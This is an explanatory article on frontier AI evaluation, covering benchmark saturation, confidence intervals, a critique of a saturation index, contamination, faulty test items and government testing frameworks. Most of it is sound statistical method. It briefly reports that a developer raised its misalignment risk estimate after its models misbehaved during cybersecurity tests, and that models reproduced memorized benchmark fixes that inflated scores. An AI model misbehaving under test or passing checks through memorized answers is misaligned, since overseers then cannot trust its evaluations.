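# Frontier AI evaluation: saturated benchmarks, unreported uncertainty and one-off certification

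## What an evaluation result is used to claim

Frontier AI evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly large language models, to find out what they can do and how they behave. Developers test a model before they release it, government institutes test it for national security risks, and companies consult the scores when they choose what to buy. Much of this work produces a score such as "93% correct", which often supports weaker claims than readers assume. Strong models may all score near the top of a test, so that it no longer distinguishes between them. The score may be reported without an estimate of how much it could vary by chance. The system in use may also have changed since it was tested, even though its approval still stands.

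### Benchmarks, items and graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. A grader marks the answers. The grader can be a person, a program that checks the output, or another AI model working from written criteria. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside testers to check AI graders against human judgments on a representative sample of answers.

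Which model ranks first can depend on the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists five models' results on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work, under two rules. Fable 5.2 leads when answers are scored against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, with 66.1% to another model's 61.2%. That other model leads by 1800 to 1785 on Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons.

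Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and computing budget an evaluator uses to try to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, for models in a bare setup and models in the best available scaffold. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and break a job into steps. In late 2024 the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, though the difference has since narrowed. A low score may therefore reflect either a weak model or weak elicitation. Scores can also come out too high, if evaluators tune their prompts on the same items that produce the final score. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes.

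### The model and the system built on it

People use a model as part of a system, whose configuration consists of the model and its instructions, tools, filters, settings and serving software. Two products can therefore share a model and differ in what they will do for a user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of how well Mythos finds security flaws is poor evidence of what an ordinary Fable user can obtain. Testing Fable with its safeguards on may also badly understate what the model can do without them.

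Developers can also add to a system after testing it. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. On September 29 it added an appendix to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). Scores from before the launch may not apply to an agent that runs continuously. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the International Network agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but have not settled how. In August, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, proposed one framework for assessing AI systems by their real-world outcomes.

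### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers know their own models best, and outside evaluators rely on what developers provide. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. It took no payment and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. This was still an outside check, but a more limited one than a buyer might expect from the term "independent evaluation".

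Governments have built their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute began evaluating frontier systems in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the time of its trends report. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says this testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

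Large decisions depend on evaluation results. Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its capabilities had risen so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework, and reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it significantly strengthened the model's protections as a result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports, and most of them will never see the tests.

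In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump directed agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the process is weak because the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside validation. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News's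 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders cannot check whether the tests behind a designation still distinguish between strong models.

### Three kinds of claim

People use evaluation results to support three kinds of claims: that one model is better than another, that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that a system meets a requirement and may be deployed. Each kind needs different evidence, and a test that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

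**Comparisons.** Some comparisons are easy. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of paid freelance projects, Anthropic's table gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3% and the next model 21.3%. Others come down to a point or two. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes that model's election integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but within the margin of error, which is the right way to report a gap that chance could explain. Saturation does the most damage here. As the leading models approach a benchmark's ceiling, a better model has less and less room to show that it is better, and careful statistics can only confirm that the test has stopped separating them. (A saturation index puts a number on how far this has gone.)

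Some evaluation results are used to rule out a capability. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, partly because the model shared several weaknesses that had counted as disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) was more tentative about Claude Mythos 5.2, writing that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

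Ruling out a capability is harder than demonstrating one, which takes only a single success. A failure shows only that the model failed on that attempt, with those tools and that prompt. Readers need to know how capable the model could be, given the results, and they can't learn this from a score alone. Unreported uncertainty is therefore probably the worst of the weaknesses for rule-out claims, especially because some of it comes from elicitation and can't be calculated with a formula. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. Saturation also weakens rule-out claims, because once a model passes every test used to rule out a dangerous capability, the evaluator has no failure to cite and must rely on judgment.

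**Approvals.** The requirement behind an approval may come from a law, a contract or a developer's own policy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test's design supports its result), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Few requirements can be reduced to one number. One way for a model to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

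Point-in-time certification, meaning approval based on a single test that people go on treating as valid, affects approvals more than other claims. An approval is a claim about future use, and both the system and the evaluators' knowledge can change after the test. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from September 23 and concern one snapshot of the model, which Anthropic launched nearly seven weeks later. The 5.1 models are an example of a change in knowledge. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. One response is to have approvals expire after a set time or a specified change.

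### Construct validity

Each of these claims also depends on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures. A set of law questions might measure legal reasoning or merely recall of famous cases, and the score would look the same either way. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats validity as a property of a particular claim, never of a test alone. A score usually reaches a decision through a chain of inferences, from the score to a general ability, from the ability to a product's performance, and from there to permission to use the product. Even good evidence for each step doesn't justify the decision if the steps concern different systems or different kinds of work. In Reynolds's example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or invented content, because of how they had built them, but researchers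 later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Bean and colleagues, whose survey Reynolds cites, documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks. Difficulty labels can also mislead. NIST, in its *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation, found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers had assigned to items in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, and how difficult those items were for 22 leading models.

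### The standard error, with 200 items

Adding more items of the same kind does nothing for construct validity. It does reduce the effect of chance, which an evaluator can calculate. Suppose that a model would answer a share *p* of all items of some kind correctly. An evaluator who draws *n* of those items at random will measure a score near *p*, but seldom exactly *p*, because another draw would have held a few more easy items or a few more hard ones. Each item scores 1 or 0 and has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent items divides that variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates:

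standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The true *p* is unknown, so the evaluator uses the measured score in its place. The 95% confidence interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repeated studies, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value, which here is the model's accuracy on the wider population of similar items. NIST shows that this simple calculation gives intervals that are too wide for the model's accuracy on only the items in the benchmark.

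Now take a benchmark of 200 items on which model A scores 90% and model B scores 93%.

| | Correct answers | Score | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 of 200 | 90% | 2.1 points | 85.8% to 94.2% |
| Model B | 186 of 200 | 93% | 1.8 points | 89.5% to 96.5% |

A's interval is about 4 points either way, which is already wider than the 3-point gap between the models. The gap has a standard error of its own. For two independent scores the variances add, so it is the square root of 2.1² + 1.8², or about 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead therefore runs from roughly −2.5 to +8.5 points. If the two models were in truth equally good, a gap of 3 points or more in one direction or the other would still turn up in more than a quarter of such tests. B may well be the better model, but six extra correct answers are weak evidence for it. (Because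 both models answered the same items, a paired comparison can often sharpen the estimate, as can a larger sample.)

The same figures also matter for approvals. Suppose a buyer requires at least 90% accuracy on this kind of work. Model A scores exactly 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be 86%. Model B scores 93%, and even its interval extends just below 90%. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement has to compare the requirement with the lower end of a confidence interval, which with 200 items is several percentage points below the score.

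The simple formula can fail for rule-out claims. If a model fails all 200 items, its measured *p* is 0 and so is the calculated standard error, which wrongly implies that the model could never succeed. The 200 failures are good evidence only that success is rare on similar items under the same elicitation.

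## Checking whether a benchmark still separates the best models

Suppose the five best models score between 90% and 93% on a benchmark. An evaluator who wants to rank them needs to know whether those gaps are bigger than chance would produce. If they aren't, the evaluator also needs to know whether a better model could score clearly higher.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

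A saturated benchmark will not start ranking the leading models again, so the evaluator needs another one. A stagnated benchmark may recover when a new kind of model scores clearly higher than the rest. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of such a recovery. It is often hard to tell whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnated, because good estimates of its noise and ceiling are rare.

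Some researchers instead call a benchmark saturated once models reach human level. Akhtar and colleagues avoid this definition because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. 52 gave no human baseline, and of the other 49, only one gave a time limit for the people tested. They also avoid it because human level has little to do with ranking models. If people average 70% and three models score 75%, 82% and 90%, all three have passed human level, but a large enough test still separates them.

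### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1, using only the top scores on a public leaderboard and the number of items, *n*. Call the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅. The first step is to replace *n* with a much smaller "effective" sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n*^0.5

They do this so that the result won't depend too heavily on the size of the test. Next comes the standard error of the gap between first and fifth place, from the same formula as for any two independent scores:

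SE = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*ₑ + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*n*ₑ )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *R*, and the index follows from *R*:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when five models tie, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything smaller "very low".

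If a benchmark has 200 items and the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 90%, the effective sample size is √200, or about 14. The standard error of the gap is then 10.5 percentage points, so *R* is 3/10.5, or about 0.29. This gives an index of 0.92, which is very high saturation.

When the same calculation uses all 200 items, the standard error is again 2.8 points, as found earlier for the same two scores. *R* rises to 1.08 and the index drops to 0.31, barely above "low". Only the convention for counting items differs between the two calculations.

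Sampling theory doesn't justify counting 200 items as 14. Some discount is defensible, because leaderboard scores contain noise that the formula leaves out, such as differences in prompts and graders. But taking the square root of the number of items discounts large tests far more than small ones, reducing 10,000 items to 100, and leaderboard noise seems unlikely to grow in that way.

### What the index found in 60 benchmarks

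Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met other criteria, such as good leaderboard data, then added some to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's top five scores and its properties.

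Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The researchers also tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate fastest.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | 52 public, 8 private | No significant difference |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only ones were more often saturated, but were 16 months older on average |
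| Human-written benchmarks last longer than synthetic ones | Expert, crowdsourced, mixed and synthetic | Expert-written ones were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age; synthetic ones were too new to judge |
| Closed answer formats, such as multiple choice, saturate faster | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular benchmarks saturate faster | All, by age, citations and use in developers' reports | A weak trend with age; popularity was not significant after allowing for age |
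| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

They then fitted a regression that predicts the index from all these properties together, along with test size and known quality problems. Age and test size had the most consistent effects: older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less. Private items, open answers and varied wording made no reliable difference. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmarks saturate mainly because developers optimize against them for years and because small tests can't resolve small differences. (Contamination and faulty items may contribute as well.)

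### How far to trust these findings

The regression links test size to the index partly because the index is itself calculated using test size. If a benchmark had four times as many items and the scores stayed the same, *R*² would double and the index would be squared. In the example above, the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.85, out of the top group. The regression also explains a suspiciously large share of the variation, about 88%. With nine kinds of predictor and only 60 benchmarks, some of that is probably overfitting.

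The evidence that older benchmarks are more often saturated is weaker than the abstract suggests. By this measure, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The first figure may be more useful to an evaluator, because it shows that a recent release date is poor evidence that a benchmark still separates the best models.

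Akhtar and colleagues say that hiding test items "shows no protective effect", but they had only eight private benchmarks. If about half of each group were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between private and public benchmarks would extend roughly 37 percentage points either way. Hiding items could make saturation much less likely, or even more likely, and a study this small could easily miss the effect. The safer conclusion is that keeping items private doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will avoid saturation for long.

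The exponent of 0.5 is a bigger problem. When Akhtar and colleagues changed it to 1, which uses the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. With an exponent of 0, which ignores test size, 23.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. They report that most benchmarks moved only to a neighboring label, but their five worked cases show that some moved further. The last column below repeats the calculation with the full number of items.

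| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | *R* | Index | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

All five benchmarks change labels, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, goes from "high" to "very low". The headline figure of 29 saturated benchmarks therefore depends heavily on one choice that has no strong justification. The index is reasonable for sorting benchmarks from more to less compressed, but not for deciding whether to retire one.

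The labels also don't fit well with the paper's own significance test. Akhtar and colleagues count the top models as alike unless *R* is at least 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, fails that test with an *R* of 1.23, yet they describe it as retaining "strong discriminative power". They are probably right about the exam, because *R* would be 8.7 if it were calculated with all 2,500 items. Using the square root of the number of items hides the separation.

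Finally, the index measures only the first half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index of the five, 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include both saturated and stagnated ones.

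For the same gap between two models, the formula gives a slightly lower index when scores are near the ceiling, which is the wrong direction for detecting a ceiling. With 200 items, a 3-point gap gives an index of 0.97 if the scores are 60% and 57%, but 0.77 if they are 99% and 96%. This is statistically sound, since scores vary less by chance near the ceiling, but an evaluator has to check for the ceiling separately.

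Other measures have weaknesses too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) screened out benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and excluded only four. A benchmark can easily pass that screen and still fail to separate the top five models. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a score based on the spread of results relative to their average and on the share of model pairs more than 2 points apart. The paper treats a score above 0.4 as good. Five models that average 90% can't produce a score that high, whatever their individual results, so the measure is better suited to models of mixed ability than to comparing the best ones.

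### A procedure for evaluators

The index is mainly useful to someone who has only leaderboard scores. An evaluator who can run the models or get their answers can do much better.

1. Run every model of interest on the same items under the same conditions, and keep the result for each item. Leaderboard scores often come from different setups, which can scramble a ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its results with those of HELM, a public evaluation project. On four benchmarks that required answers in an exact format, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of just 0.25, probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first.

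2. Count the items on which the models differ. An item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't help to rank them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 items about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 items correctly and none answered 5 others, so more than a third of the benchmark did nothing to separate them. The test is still a fair record of what the models know, but it has fewer useful items for ranking than its size suggests.

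3. Compare the models item by item. For each pair, subtract one model's result from the other's on every item and take the standard deviation of these differences. Dividing it by √*n* gives the paired standard error, as *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains. It is usually smaller than the unpaired one because it removes the effect of some items being harder than others. Suppose that in the 200-item example the best model alone is right on 10 items and the fifth model alone is right on 4. The standard error of the 3-point gap is then 1.9 points instead of 2.8. That is a real improvement, though still not enough to separate them.

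4. Allow for the number of comparisons. Five models make ten pairs, and the more pairs an evaluator tests, the likelier it is that one will look different by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs, brought this down to 4%. Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, offers a free Python library for comparisons of this kind. Reanalyzing nine models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Chandrahas found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant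 after correction.

5. Resample the items and rank the models again, thousands of times. This shows how much the order depends on which items happened to be in the test. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of 10,000 resamples. That benchmark clearly still picks out a leader.

6. If the top models are alike, count the leader's errors. Even a perfect model can beat the leader only on items that the leader got wrong. If two models are equally good, each item on which they differ is like a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way 1 time in 16, or 6%. Six do so 1 time in 32, or 3%. So if the leader has made five errors or fewer, not even a perfect score would be significantly better at the usual 5% level, however many items the test has. The best score on MATH-500 in the study by Akhtar and colleagues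 was 99.2%, which is four errors. That benchmark is saturated in the full sense. LiveBench, with about 200 errors left, has stagnated.

A leading model with more than five errors may still be at the ceiling if the answer keys for the items it missed are wrong, so someone should read those items. The evaluator should also repeat the whole procedure when a new model joins the top group, because a verdict on a benchmark goes out of date as new models appear. Akhtar and colleagues took their scores from leaderboards that often omit recent models, so their verdicts may already be out of date.

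*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of step 5 to 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, while the third-place entry did so in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading tier, meaning that their plausible ranks overlapped. Each resample contained only about 270 tasks, so the ranks probably varied more than they would with 500, but there was still no clear winner. The leading tier had more than one member on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined.

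Xu and colleagues also estimated how much luck inflates a winning score. The model that comes first among many similar ones has probably had a favorable set of tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified this added about 0.9 points to the top score. That score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than this inflation. To test their correction for this luck, they picked a winner using half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Averaged over benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

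### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when top scores converge near the ceiling of a well-designed benchmark that measures a clearly defined ability, models may have mastered the task. A buyer who needs exactly that task done can then choose among the leaders on price or speed. The benchmark can also remain a minimum requirement for new models, since failing it would indicate a problem.

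A high benchmark score can be mistaken for mastery of the whole field. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on benchmarks with known validity problems, where it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been settled. Even a sound benchmark may be too easy. Two Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older materials science benchmark. A buyer could reasonably conclude that they are equally good at the subject, but their scores differ by 18.7 points on the harder problems in *FrontierMat*.

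## Why benchmarks saturate

The two Qwen models tied on MaScQA because its questions had become too easy for both. This is the most ordinary cause of saturation, and it can happen even if every question is sound and no developer has trained on any of them. Several other causes can speed up this process or produce similar results.

### Models outgrow a narrow range of difficulty

An item-response model predicts whether an AI model will answer an item correctly from the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest version puts both on one scale:

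*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The probability of a correct answer, *P*, depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. *P* is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 98% at four.

If all the items share one difficulty, the same curve gives the expected score on the whole benchmark. Rearranging the formula gives ability − difficulty = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which is −2.2 at a score of 10% and +2.2 at 90%. The score climbs from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of ability. Outside that range, a model fails or passes nearly every item.

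How much an item reveals about a model's ability also depends on *p*, the model's probability of answering it correctly. Statisticians define an item's information as the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the result. Here the slope and the variance both equal *p*(1 − *p*), so the information does too, and it falls from 0.25 at a 50% score to 0.02 at 98%. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1/√(*n* × information), so with 200 items it is about 0.14 units at a 50% score and 0.5 units at 98%. Reducing it to 0.14 at 98% would take about 2,550 items.

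Suppose a developer improves a model by one unit on the log-odds scale. On a 200-question benchmark, a model that scored 50% would now score 73%, which is 46 more correct answers. A model that scored 98% would now score 99.3%, which is two or three more.

Benchmark authors can widen the range by mixing difficulties. If half the items sit four units above the other half, a model's ability must rise by 6.8 units instead of 4.4 to take its score from 10% to 90%. But for a model in the middle, half the items are rather easy and half are rather hard, so the average item gives only 0.1 units of information, less than half the maximum. With a fixed number of items, making a benchmark useful for longer therefore makes it less precise.

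*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own slope, which is steeper when its tasks are closer together in difficulty. On the paper's ability scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, their scores would take about eight years to rise from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and about two years on one with a slope of 4. Steady progress alone is therefore enough to saturate a steep benchmark within a couple of years. This treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues accept is false but useful.

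### Developers train for known tests

Developers watch benchmark scores when they choose training data and tasks, so a well-known test becomes a target. This tendency is strongest where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Unit tests and known numerical answers make it easy to check each attempt automatically. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list training to the benchmark as one reason scores overstate what AI can do in real work.

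*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, offers some evidence that such training matters. It looks for a change of pace in four measures of progress. Three, concentrated in mathematics and programming, sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers had not focused on in training.

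That contrast comes from one benchmark, and Epoch AI could have missed a change because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Reasoning models also used more computing power when answering, as well as more reinforcement learning. The result fits the idea that developers' choice of targets drives saturation, but other explanations are possible.

Benchmark scores can rise fast even without automatic checking, as they did on the Remote Labor Index. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans and animated videos, and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.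 Anthropic's November figure for Fable 5.2 was 41.3%, as reproduced in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% where people gave it 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so a developer might benefit from training against one like it. Part of the rise also came from better elicitation. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a spending limit of $30 per project for the original tests. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticize each piece of work before submission. It changed the models and the setup together, so how much each contributed can't be determined from these scores.

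### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants, in a model's training data. A model trained on an item may reproduce the answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new items. Developers can contaminate a model accidentally. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report that programmers had already resolved in a public Python project, so the solutions were online before the benchmark existed.

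OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such leaks. For every task, GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns, changing its approach between turns. GPT-5 had the task description, the tests and the original human fix. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each answer contained. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including its line numbers.

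The questioner had the answer and might have given it away, so OpenAI had a second judge check the strongest cases for leaks. The exercise is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but much weaker evidence about scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected or how many points the exposure added. One clue to the effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never explicitly asked for, and GPT-5.2 identified in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If memory explains all 31 solutions, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score, and it may have helped on ordinary tasks as well.

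Benchmark authors can reduce the risk by keeping test items private. Mazeika and colleagues published 10 of their 240 projects and kept the other 230 private. Scale Labs says that official scores use only the private projects, but its percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (2.5% is 6 and 15.8% is 38), so they seem to include the public ones too.

### Faulty items lower the ceiling

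If a benchmark's answer key marks the right answer wrong on 5% of items, a perfect model scores about 95%. A model at 93% can then gain only 2 points by becoming more capable, though it appears to have 7 left. A model that scores above 95% must be giving some wrong answers that the key marks as correct. It may have memorized them, or it may have made the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key.

Error rates can be much higher than 5%. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) mentions a research review that found invalid question rates from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A model can still get the point on an invalid question, so subtracting these rates from 100% doesn't reliably give the highest possible score.

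SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. OpenAI created it in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It assigned at least six engineers to each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

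They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct solution with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one original fix had dealt with three bugs, but the task described only one. The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

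Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, slightly above the then-leading score of 80.9%. Models have since scored much higher. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 that June, which leaves about 22 failures in 500 tasks. If Mythos 5 took the same test, it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 faulty tasks, so most of them were evidently not impossible. A strong model can guess a likely function name, and a contaminated one can remember it. OpenAI reports that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests. The last 15 points on SWE-bench Verified probably measure skill, guesswork and memory in unknown proportions.

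OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that one too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. Some faults lowered scores and others raised them, so the benchmark has no clear ceiling. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

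The 59.4% describes tasks that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to have faults, so it doesn't represent the whole benchmark. The 16.4% covers the whole benchmark but is probably too low, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

### Good items take time to make

Experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems three times, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, and at least a sixth of the tasks that survived were still faulty. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects and discarded more than half after several rounds of checking. The projects were cheap, at an average of $41 each for work that professionals had already done. Checking them took more effort, and so does grading, because people have to open and inspect every file.

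Models keep improving while a benchmark is being built. On the item-response scale, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is a gain of 3.3 units in a little over a year. Suppose a team writes benchmark items that today's best model gets right 10% of the time, then spends six months checking them. At the same pace, the best model would score about 35% on release day, so more than a third of the benchmark's useful range would be gone before anyone else could run it.

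I'm not aware of any systematic measurement of this delay.

### How long benchmarks have lasted

Anson Ho said on Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. The dated scores below roughly fit that, but scores can rise quickly without the benchmark being saturated.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | State at the later date |
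|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 35% (model from July 2023) | 87% (July 2025), 93% (June 2026) | Probably saturated |
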